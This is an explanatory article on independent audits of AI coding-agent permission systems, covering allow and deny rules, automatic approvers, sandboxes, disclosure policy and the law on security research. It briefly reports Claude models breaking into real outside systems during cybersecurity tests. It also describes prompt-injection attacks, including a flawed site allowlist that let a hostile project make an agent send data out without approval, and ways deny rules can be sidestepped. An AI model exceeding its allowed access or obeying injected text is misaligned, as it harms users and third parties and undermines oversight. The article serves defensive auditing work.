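# Independent security audits of AI tool permission systems, and how their findings should be disclosed

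## What a permission system does and why outsiders audit it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell for running commands, a file editor, a browser and, often, accounts on other services. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and returns the results to the model. The permission system is the part of the harness that allows an action, blocks it or asks the user first. It includes any sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on files, network and processes. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on programmers' own machines, where one wrong command that the permission system allows can delete work or send a password to a stranger.

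In an independent security audit, people who do not work for the vendor check whether those limits hold. How much they can examine depends on their access level, which may cover only the installed tool or also include its source code, the parts that run on the vendor's servers, internal records and staff.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests. Before anything runs, the model proposes an action, giving the tool (the shell), a command and a short description.

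The harness first compares the proposed action with the allow, ask and deny rules, written patterns that approve an action, send it to the user or block it. Anthropic documents that the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and that the first match decides, regardless of how specific each rule is. A broad deny rule on a cloud provider's command-line program therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule names. If one line joins several commands, the harness splits it and runs the line without prompting only if every part passes. Certain read-only commands, such as listing a folder, normally run without a prompt. A test command is not among them, so unless a rule covers it, the request moves to the next step.

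In manual mode, the request then goes to an approval prompt, the dialog in which a user accepts or refuses a proposed action. Anthropic's sample dialog shows this same request, with the description "Run the test suite", the command beneath it and four choices: accept, accept and stop asking about commands of this form, accept and switch to automatic approval, or refuse. The second choice saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository, so one keypress can approve hundreds of future requests. The rule is also broader than it looks, because it matches the wording of the command, while what a test command does depends on the project's files, which the agent can edit.

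Many users no longer see that dialog. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced auto mode as the default for four subscription plans, and Anthropic has since made it the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In auto mode, an automatic approver (a model or classifier) answers most of the prompts in place of the user. Rules still apply first, then read-only actions and most edits inside the workspace (the agent's project folder) pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action does not run. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return. Anthropic states that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

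If the user has turned on the sandbox, an approved command runs inside it. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added, and the first attempt to reach a new network domain triggers a further check. These limits also apply to programs that the command starts, which matters for tests because a test runner launches other programs that no rule has examined. The sandbox does not cover built-in tools, connected tool servers or hooks (scripts that users attach to the agent's actions), which Anthropic says need a boundary around the whole process.

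These stages do not always follow a strict order. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking, relying on the sandbox's limits instead of the user's approval. Anthropic says one reason for this design is approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through repeated prompts.

The tests run, and their output goes back to the model as more text to read.

### When text misleads the model

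Attackers can exploit that returned text through prompt injection. A prompt injection is text, in something the agent reads, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It can be in a test log, a web page or a comment in a stranger's code. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's comment as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from data. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns Codex users that injection can cause the agent to fetch and follow untrusted instructions.

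A permission system that works only while the model behaves well is of little use when it matters most. It is sensible to assume that the model may at any moment propose exactly what an attacker wants, and to establish what the harness would still refuse. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's example that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can steal them from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that has found a "creative" path. This kind of boundary works whatever the reason for the action, so it also covers honest mistakes.

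An automatic approver is harder to classify because it is also a model and could be misled. Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier requests that Claude Code sends, so text from a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier still judges proposals from a model that has read the page. Only testing can show how much this separation helps.

An instruction differs from a rule for the same reason. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for the agent, such as never to publish code without approval. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls such an instruction a preference and a permission rule a control. He divides the means of control into four layers: instructions, the product's permission rules, the operating-system sandbox, and isolation around the whole session. Only the last three limit what can happen. Anthropic makes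 the same distinction, saying that the harness enforces the rules while instructions only shape what the model attempts.

If a user in auto mode types "don't push", the classifier will treat that as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

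Even a deny rule can miss the program it is meant to block, because it matches the text of a command and the same program can be started in a different form. For this reason, Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points to the sandbox instead. Because enforcement varies in strength, an auditor has to know how much the vendor promised. A command that runs although a deny rule should have matched it shows a flaw in the permission system, whereas an agent that ignores an instruction is evidence about the model.

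### How eleven agents divide the work

A lecture at UT Austin reduces the subject to two questions about an agent, what it can touch and when it must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each. In its usual configuration for a version-controlled folder, the sandbox limits writing to the workspace and temporary folders and blocks network access. The agent can run tests within those limits without asking, but it must ask before going beyond them, for example when a test needs the internet.

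OpenAI also offers an automatic approver, but uses it at a different point than Anthropic does. In Codex, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, but not routine actions that the sandbox already permits. OpenAI uses an agent for this because, it says, a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for a person. An auditor with limited time would do well to start with the sandbox in Codex, which relies mainly on it, and with the rules and classifier in Claude Code, which relies mainly on those when its sandbox is off.

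Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Harness Engineering*, for which they read the source code of eleven agents. They used releases current in July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which they used a March 2026 source snapshot that had circulated outside the company. The table summarizes their comparison.

| Agent (maker) | What decides on an action | Isolation |
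|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Rules, classifier, user prompts | Operating-system sandbox, opt-in |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Policy rules, hooks, model reviewer, user prompts | Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Four approval modes, from read-only to approve-everything | Operating-system sandbox on the same three platforms |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral) | Always, ask or never for each tool, plus path and command patterns | None |
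| OpenHands | Several risk analysers; the worst verdict wins | Containers or remote machines |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Lists of forbidden and dangerous commands, optional model check | Depends on where commands run; none locally |
| OpenCode | Rules over parsed commands; permissive inside the project | None |
| Pi | A trust check on project configuration only | None built in; extensions can add it |
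| OpenClaw | Roles and scopes, approval for some browser and plugin actions | None |
| Aider | User confirmation | None |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits on steps, time and cost; optional confirmation | Optional containers or sandbox |

Five of the eleven programs come with no isolation of their own. Size does not explain this, since Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest in the study and neither contains an operating-system sandbox. Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned prompts off. It also fixes the no-prompts setting at start-up, so injected text cannot switch it on mid-session. OpenHands has the agent rate the risk of its own actions, which would be of little use if the model had been misled. It can combine that rating with fixed pattern checks, and it treats an action as high-risk if the analyser fails.

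Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the developers argue in their documentation that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This position is defensible, and it leaves users to supply all the isolation themselves. It also changes what an audit can find, because Pi is working as its developers describe when it runs a destructive command without a permission prompt.

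Permission systems that use similar terms can behave differently. The agent tool made by Docker, a container software company, has the same three lists as Claude Code but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. If a user allows every command of a version-control program but adds an ask rule for publishing code, Claude Code asks before publishing. Docker's agent publishes without asking, because the allow rule matches first. In OpenCode the last matching rule wins, so the result depends on the order in which the user wrote the rules. None of these orders is wrong in itself, but an auditor who assumes one product works like another will report flaws that do not exist and overlook real ones.

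### Why the vendor's own tests leave gaps

Vendors test their permission systems with the advantage of having the full source code, the server-side parts and the records of past incidents, but gaps still reach users. The version notes in Anthropic's documentation include two examples from Claude Code. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written through a symbolic link (a file-system alias for another folder) did not apply when the agent used the folder's real location. Before version 2.1.257, Claude Code did not check files that a shell command reads by redirection. Anthropic has closed both gaps. The notes do not record whether staff or outsiders found them, so they are evidence only that such gaps occur in released software.

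Outside auditors can find flaws that a tool's developers miss. This is partly because people who write a rule matcher tend to test the forms of command they had in mind when they wrote it, while outsiders tend to try others. There are also many combinations to test, because operating systems, permission modes, settings files and third-party gateways all interact.

Every permission prompt takes the user's time. OpenAI writes of the "large productivity costs" of constant approval, and Anthropic presents auto mode as a balance between users' wish not to be interrupted and the need to avoid harm. Where to strike that balance is a legitimate product decision, but the company that gains from fewer interruptions also judges whether the remaining checks are good enough. Customers who read only that a system passed an internal test cannot tell how rigorous the test was. This seems to be the best reason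 for outside audits, and it would hold even if every vendor's engineers were excellent.

Outside auditors usually see less of the system than the vendor does, and they may need safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. Their results also go out of date quickly. Soldani checked his handbook against Claude Code 2.1.246 in late August 2026 and against 2.1.322, 76 version numbers later, on 12 November. Outsiders also make mistakes. Barbaste and colleagues had to correct their April edition, which showed Codex's policy rules in the wrong language. An audit report that names the version, describes the method and records the vendor's reply helps readers catch such errors.

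### Disclosing the code and disclosing a flaw

After auditors find something, someone must decide who learns of it and when. Full publication makes the findings public immediately. Secrecy keeps them inside the vendor with no release date. Controlled disclosure shares them first with chosen parties under agreed terms, including rules on what becomes public and when. Flaws are usually handled through coordinated disclosure, in which a private report to the vendor is followed by publication by a deadline, commonly 90 days. The period between report and publication is called the embargo.

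All three policies can apply to the permission code or to a particular flaw in it. The permission code consists of the software that matches rules, the default policies, the automatic approver's instructions, and the sandbox set-up. A flaw might, for example, let a command run that a deny rule should have stopped.

Delaying disclosure of a flaw gives the vendor time to write a fix and users time to install it, after which the details are much less useful to an attacker. The delay can lose its value if a second party finds the same flaw independently, and the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation by users, can outlast the embargo. Permission code as a whole, by contrast, has no fix to wait for, so a vendor that withheld its source for 90 days and then released it would gain little unless it spent that time repairing particular flaws. The practical choices for the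 code are to publish it, keep it closed indefinitely, or show it to selected people, and publication is hard to reverse.

Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw is also riskier than publishing code, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. With only the code, they must still search for a weakness, and defenders can search the same code.

Whether a vendor publishes its code is a separate decision from how it discloses flaws. It can publish the code and still ask researchers to report flaws privately, or keep the code closed and publish an advisory for every flaw it fixes. Someone can consistently think that keeping permission code secret achieves nothing and still want an unfixed flaw in that code kept private for three months. A vendor can also publish only part of its code. Anthropic has released its sandboxing code as open source while the rest of Claude Code remains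 closed, and OpenAI keeps the default policy of Codex's reviewer in a public repository.

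## Setting the scope and choosing the level of access

An audit starts from a promise the vendor has made, usually in a line of documentation. A promise like "the agent cannot write outside the workspace" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is trying to make the agent write there, which of the agent's tools count, or whether a write that the user approved is a breach. Two auditors could therefore correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

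### Turning a promise into a testable claim

Auditors can remove most of that ambiguity by specifying six things before they begin: the attacker, the starting state, the tool version, the settings, the forbidden effect and the pass condition. The table lists these for the workspace promise, with Claude Code and its sandbox as the example.

| Part of the claim | Workspace example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Writes the text of one project file that the agent will read. Has no account on the machine and cannot change the tool's settings. The auditor assumes that the model will propose any shell command this person wants. |
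| Starting state | A fresh virtual machine with one ordinary user account, a small project as the workspace, and marked files in four outside places where that account can normally write: the home folder, the tool's own settings folder, a neighbouring folder with a similar name, and a folder that a link inside the workspace leads to. |
| Tool version | Claude Code 2.1.322 on a named Linux release, with automatic updates off and the test date on record. |
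| Settings | Sandbox on, no extra writable folders, no allow rules. The auditor refuses any request to run a command outside the sandbox. |
| Forbidden effect | A shell command, or a program it starts, creates, changes, renames or deletes a file outside the workspace and the session's temporary folder. |
| Pass condition | After each test, a comparison of the virtual disk before and after finds no forbidden change, and two control runs behave as expected. |

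The assumption about the model matters most, because if the auditor only planted a hostile instruction, a model that ignored it would produce a pass even with a broken sandbox. The auditor can instead ask the agent to run each command, since the sandbox should block a write outside the workspace regardless of who requested it. The audit also deliberately assumes an attacker with few powers. Someone who already runs programs on the machine can write outside the workspace without the agent's help, so a failure against that person would reveal little about the sandbox.

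Anthropic's documentation permits writes to some extra folders, so a write to one of them is not a breach, even if the short form of the promise suggests otherwise. The auditor should copy such exceptions into the claim before testing and ask the vendor about any case the documentation leaves unclear. An exception first raised after a failed test looks like an excuse, and agreeing on the wording early leaves less room to argue later that the behaviour was intended.

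Past flaws are a good guide to where the marked files should go. The linked folder is included because Claude Code once failed to apply a deny rule through such a link. The neighbouring folder is included because of a flaw described in *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, a case study by the security-testing firm Praetorian. A file-access server that Anthropic publishes for use with agents checked only the start of a location's path before allowing access, so an agent could reach files outside the permitted folders.

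Two control runs help confirm that a passed test means the sandbox blocked the write. In one, the agent writes a file inside the workspace, which should succeed. In the other, the auditor turns the sandbox off, approves the same write outside the workspace and checks that it succeeds. If it still fails, something other than the sandbox was stopping it, and the original test is not evidence that the sandbox works. The auditor should also run an idle session first and note which files the tool changes for its own record-keeping. Because the agent's account of what it did is only more text from the model, the auditor should check the disk directly.

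A sandbox should give the same answer every time, so a few repetitions of each case are enough. An automatic approver may give different answers to the same case, so a claim about one has to state a failure rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 3%, and an auditor needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. These limits apply only to proposals like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

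The finished claim is much narrower than the promise. It covers only shell commands, so anything that runs outside the sandbox needs its own claims. For the built-in file editor, the forbidden effect would be a write outside the workspace that no rule, user or classifier had approved. The shell claim also covers only one configuration, which users must opt into. Three operating systems, four permission modes and a sandbox that is on or off already make 24 combinations. When time is limited, it seems best to test the default settings first, because most people use them, and then the strictest settings, because the people who choose them are relying on the promise.

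Pinning the version keeps the result meaningful only for a short time. When Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses with copies from one quarter earlier, they had to substantially revise three of their general observations. A version number also identifies only the software on the user's machine. The vendor can change a classifier on its own servers without releasing a new client, so the claim includes a date.

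### What each level of access can reveal

Once the claims are written, the auditor can work out what access is needed to test them. The table lists levels of access, from what any customer has to what is available only by invitation.

| Access level | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Cost and risk to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tool | Whether a forbidden effect occurs in the product people use | Which component stopped an action; whether untried cases would fail | Very small: the auditor needs an ordinary account |
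| Shipped client, opened and inspected | Built-in lists, matching logic, undocumented defaults | Decisions made on servers; the developers' tests and comments | Small: every customer already holds the program |
| Source code | How each check works, which cases the developers considered, which controls are missing | Whether the released build and its live settings match the code | Possible leak of trade secrets; staff time. Nothing extra if the code is public |
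| Server-side rules and approver prompts | What the classifier sees, its instructions, who can change them | How often it errs in real work | A leak could help attackers phrase requests that pass; a safe test service costs money to build |
| Internal logs and incident records | Failures in real use, near misses, time taken to repair them | Failures that nobody logged | Exposure of users' private data, unfixed flaws and legal liability |
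| Staff | Reasons for design choices, known weak points, unwritten exceptions | What staff do not know or prefer not to tell | Engineers' time; little control over what they mention |

These levels do not follow a strict order. Any researcher can read the source code of Codex and its reviewer's default policy, but OpenAI's incident records are as inaccessible as any other company's.

An auditor who tests only the installed tool, supplying inputs and observing outputs, has what the literature on AI auditing calls black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can try new cases themselves, the method works whatever is inside the system, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also avoids some risks of deeper access. The argument is particularly strong for permission systems,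 because their guarantees usually concern effects on a disk or network that anyone can observe.

But an auditor who observes only from outside can learn little about causes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such access prevents auditors from studying components, such as input and output filters, separately. In Claude Code, data may stay on the machine because a deny rule matched, the classifier blocked the upload, the sandbox blocked the network or the model never proposed the upload. An auditor who sees only that nothing left the machine may conclude that the sandbox stopped an upload the model never attempted.

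Praetorian's finding in Claude Code shows how far a researcher can get by inspecting the shipped client as well as observing its behavior. Siddhant Kalgutkar, an engineer at the firm, was using the tool to review code when he noticed that it asked permission before fetching pages from some websites but not others. He guessed that the program contained a list of preapproved sites. Further observation could have shown him which sites were on the list, but not how the program compared an address with it.

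So he examined the program's code. Anthropic ships it in a deliberately hard-to-read form, which he reversed with a standard tool, and he used Claude Code itself to help tidy the result. He found the list, along with a mistake in how the program compared sites against it. The check looked only at the beginning of a site's name, so an attacker's site could pass as a trusted one. In a test against his own server, a project containing hostile instructions led the agent to send data out without an approval prompt. Anthropic acknowledged his report within a day and soon released a fix. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24052 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

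A patient outsider might have found this flaw by trying odd site names. Reading the comparison confirmed it, and neither step required Anthropic's cooperation. The same method would have failed if the check had run on Anthropic's servers. It is also slow, because the auditor has to reconstruct what the developers could have provided.

Auditors can use source code to show that something is absent, which they cannot do by testing alone. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of tests can show that a failure exists, but not that none does. Someone with the source can establish that a product has no sandbox, or that every file write passes through a single check. Missing source code also limits research. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Rombaut's parallel study of thirteen coding agents left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the code.

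Auditors can also draw wrong conclusions from source code. A released program may contain switches that the vendor sets remotely, or an auditor may misread which of two checks runs first. Auditors should therefore confirm anything they infer from the code on the installed tool.

Server-side access lets the auditor examine the automatic approver, which is itself a model, so research on auditing models applies directly. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access, meaning full access to a model's internal numbers, partly because it lets an auditor make stronger attacks by calculating which change to an input moves the model fastest towards a wrong answer. They report that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both leading models in 2023, by computing attacks on open models and then transferring them. Most claims in a permission audit probably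 don't need white-box access. The approver's instructions, an exact description of what it receives, and permission to send it thousands of proposals would be enough to settle most questions about it.

A vendor can provide some of this without handing over the instructions. Casper and colleagues describe a proposed arrangement in which auditors get complete access to a mock version of a system, build their tests on it and submit them to run on the real one. An auditor could likewise develop proposals against a stand-in approver and receive only verdicts from the real one. But the vendor would know the tests in advance, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers can then adjust behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Withholding some cases until the day of the run would reduce that danger.

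Logs record what happened when no auditor was watching, and they can contain incidents that nobody has noticed. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant records. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

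The failure was in a test environment and not in a product's permission system, but it still shows that preparing records for an outside reader can expose a gap before the reader opens them. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them automatically, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This review found no other case of similar severity. An outside team with access to logs of that size would also have to rely on automated searches, and should ask who wrote the searches and what they leave out.

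Access to staff is the rarest level, and it was only a proposal until October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. The arrangement covers the risks of Anthropic's models in general rather than Claude Code's permissions, but the same method could be used to audit those. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A conversation with an engineer can lead an auditor to the weakest check in an afternoon, but other people must still be able to reproduce the finding.

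### The argument over deeper access

The reasons to give auditors more than the installed tool are mostly practical. Auditors who have read the code and documentation spend less time rebuilding what the vendor already has. If they know what the vendor tested, they can test something else. They can also trace a failure to its cause and tell the vendor what to repair. Casper and colleagues also argue that developers who expect outsiders to examine their decisions have a reason to take fewer risks.

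Unpublished material can also change a reviewer's verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report for METR. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

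Vendors have given several reasons for withholding information and access. Anthropic states that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this statement and call it unsubstantiated. They also observe that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see.

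The commercial argument seems weak for permission code. A rule matcher does not reveal how a company trains its models, and OpenAI and Google publish the harnesses of their own coding agents without obvious harm to their business. The commercial argument is stronger for an approver's training data. The security argument is strongest for incident records, which can contain both customers' private files and descriptions of unfixed flaws.

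Secrets can also leak from an auditor. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. That attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but it still treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A vendor reading this could reasonably ask for better protection before sending its incident records to any auditor, and most audit teams are smaller and less experienced than METR.

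Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with the same problem. Auditors can work through an interface that answers queries without releasing the underlying files. They can also read sensitive material on the vendor's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality terms, as financial auditors do. The vendor's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal structures, a company may have less control over a visiting auditor than over an employee.

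These safeguards suit some levels of access better than others. A reading room works well for source code, which an auditor can study for a week and leave behind, but less well for logs, because the vendor must first remove personal data and may remove evidence with it.

The sensible level of access depends on the claim. The installed tool is enough to refute the workspace claim, since a change to one marked file disproves it, but source code would make a favourable result much more convincing. Testing a claim about how rarely the approver errs requires server-side access or a very large number of trials. Only incident records can confirm that a vendor has kept a promise to repair every reported bypass within a month. The final report should state what access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues make this one of their two main conclusions, because readers cannot interpret an audit result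 without knowing what the auditor could see.

### Money, contracts and the freedom to publish

The vendor decides who gets deep access and can revoke it, so an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, though it has accepted free access and usage credits from the companies it evaluates. It commits to disclosing any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

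*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. The essay also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This last objection matters for Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank cannot remove its examiners.

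An auditor's independence matters most when a favourable report rests on private material. If an auditor reports that an agent wrote outside its workspace, and names the version and settings, anyone with the product can check the claim, whatever the auditor's personal ties. When an auditor reports finding no problems, readers must trust that the auditor looked hard. Deep access increases their reliance on that trust, because few others can repeat the work.

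Contracts can compromise an audit even when the auditor is scrupulous. Vendors normally ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they share anything internal. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under what it described as a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account, and added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

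Anthropic's terms of October 2026, quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Syzov, 2026), give the evaluator more freedom. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks Anthropic was justified, provided it does not reveal what it removed.

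For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. This is better than redacting without telling them, but they still cannot check the reasoning.

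A contract for auditing a permission system could be less restrictive, because little of the evidence would concern model training. An NDA can reasonably protect users' data permanently and the details of an unfixed flaw until an agreed date. Without that date, the vendor could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. The NDA should not let the vendor conceal that the audit took place, what access the auditor had, which claims failed or how much the vendor removed.

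Auditors also need to protect their freedom to disclose what they could have learned without the vendor's help. Suppose a researcher signs an NDA to read the source code and later finds a flaw by using the installed tool. The vendor may claim that the idea came from the confidential code, and the researcher will have trouble proving otherwise. The contract should exempt from confidentiality anything the auditor can demonstrate on the public product. Auditors would also be wise to finish testing the installed tool, and file dated records of the tests, before signing anything.

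Auditors who need no invitation may have a different interest, because many of the firms that look for flaws in agents also sell testing or protection for them, and an alarming discovery is good advertising. Praetorian's account of its Claude Code finding ends with an offer of the firm's services. In it, Praetorian also suggests that effective sandboxing for coding agents "might be fundamentally impossible", because an agent needs real files, keys and passwords to do its work. Anthropic confirmed and fixed the flaw, so readers need not rely on Praetorian's word for it. The general claim about sandboxing has no such support, and it goes too far, because a harness can keep many credentials outside the sandbox and still let the agent work on the code.

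## Getting legal permission and building a safe test setup

An auditor who signs no agreement with the vendor keeps the freedom to publish, but the law still limits the testing. Asking an agent to write a file outside its workspace on the auditor's own computer raises few legal problems. Probing the vendor's servers or letting the agent into a stranger's account can be a crime. Reverse engineering the client program mainly raises copyright and contract issues.

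### Which law applies to which act

Computer misuse laws forbid people to access computer systems without authorisation. The main ones are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain. Auditors can authorise tests on their own machines, so these laws matter once a test reaches someone else's systems. This can easily happen, because the agent's model usually runs on the vendor's servers and many users connect their agents to code hosts, mail and other services. A subscription permits ordinary requests to the model, but it doesn't permit searching the vendor's servers for vulnerabilities.

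An auditor can't assume that the law will treat the agent, rather than a person, as the one accessing a website. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled on an AI browser made by Perplexity that shopped on Amazon for its users. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the CFAA. It lifted an order that had kept the browser off Amazon. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court decided only that these facts did not show access by Perplexity, and did not rule on authorisation. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a website can shut out an agent sent by its own customer. Mike Masnick of Techdirt takes the ruling to mean that a person does the accessing, and that the hard part is working out which person. In an audit, the obvious candidate is whoever chose the target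 and started the agent.

Britain had no statutory defence for good-faith researchers when the government announced plans in May 2026 to amend the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans, who said the new defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the tests personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming it. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, or about 300 people.

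Such a defence would be nearly useless for a permission audit, because a finding means little until the auditor has confirmed the effect, and an agent necessarily does part of the work. The plans did not address tests run by an AI system. The Home Office linked the reform to a National Security Bill, and by August Parliament had passed the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026*. Anyone working under British law should check that Act for a new defence before assuming the old position still holds.

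Criminal law in the European Union is largely national, so whether an audit is legal can depend on the country. In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper from Germany's informatics society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) list the German provisions that affect researchers, including the criminal offences of spying on and altering data, the exceptions to trade-secret protection, and two copyright provisions on studying and decompiling software. In August 2026 they were still recommending changes to the law.

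Copyright law matters when an auditor looks inside the client software, as Praetorian's engineer did with Claude Code. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Encrypted code probably counts as locked, but code that is merely hard to read may not. A temporary exemption permits good-faith security research until October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the head of the Office announced plans on 28 October 2026 to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The research exemption therefore looks likely to continue until 2030.

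In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. Suzy Wilson of the Office explained in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing rate limits as techniques that do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The CFAA and other laws may still apply to them.

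The EU's 2009 directive on software copyright allows a lawful user to observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract cannot remove that right. British law has the same rule. The right to decompile a program, or turn it back into readable code, is narrower and mainly serves to make other software work with it. Auditors in Europe are therefore on firmer legal ground when they test an installed tool than when they decompile it.

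Contracts can prohibit acts that no statute prohibits. Software terms commonly ban reverse engineering, and a vendor can sue customers who break the terms or close their accounts. An auditor who opens a second account after a ban may comply with section 1201 and still break the contract. Codex's source is public, so auditors don't have to reverse engineer the client, but the terms of the model service still apply to every request.

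### What the safe harbours leave out

Governments, individual vendors and bug bounty programmes (in which companies pay researchers for reporting flaws) all offer some form of safe harbour, but each safe harbour binds only the party that gives it.

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Vendors such as GitHub and IBM (2025) publish their own promises. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, offers one standard text for security research and another for AI research, and explains both in *Safe Harbor*. The table compares these with the DMCA exemption.

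| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors should decline CFAA charges for good-faith security research | Private lawsuits, state law and account bans; gives researchers no enforceable right |
| DMCA research exemption | Permission to get round technical locks on software | Every other law, including the CFAA |
| GitHub's bounty terms | No legal action and no report to law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations; a limited exemption from site policies | Third parties that have made no such promise |
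| IBM's policy | Support for good-faith testing of security flaws | Research that fails any of several added conditions |
| HackerOne's security text | Authorisation for good-faith research on software and infrastructure; on by default for new programmes | Systems outside the programme's scope; other organisations |
| HackerOne's AI text | The same for probing model behaviour and safety bypasses | Programmes that have not opted in; systems outside their scope |

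A permission audit can need both HackerOne texts because it may test both software and model behaviour. A deny rule that fails to match a command is a software flaw, while an automatic approver that accepts a cleverly worded request arguably has a fault in model behaviour, which a security programme may exclude. Companies can adopt either text without the other, so an auditor who plans to test both kinds of control should look for both texts or ask the company.

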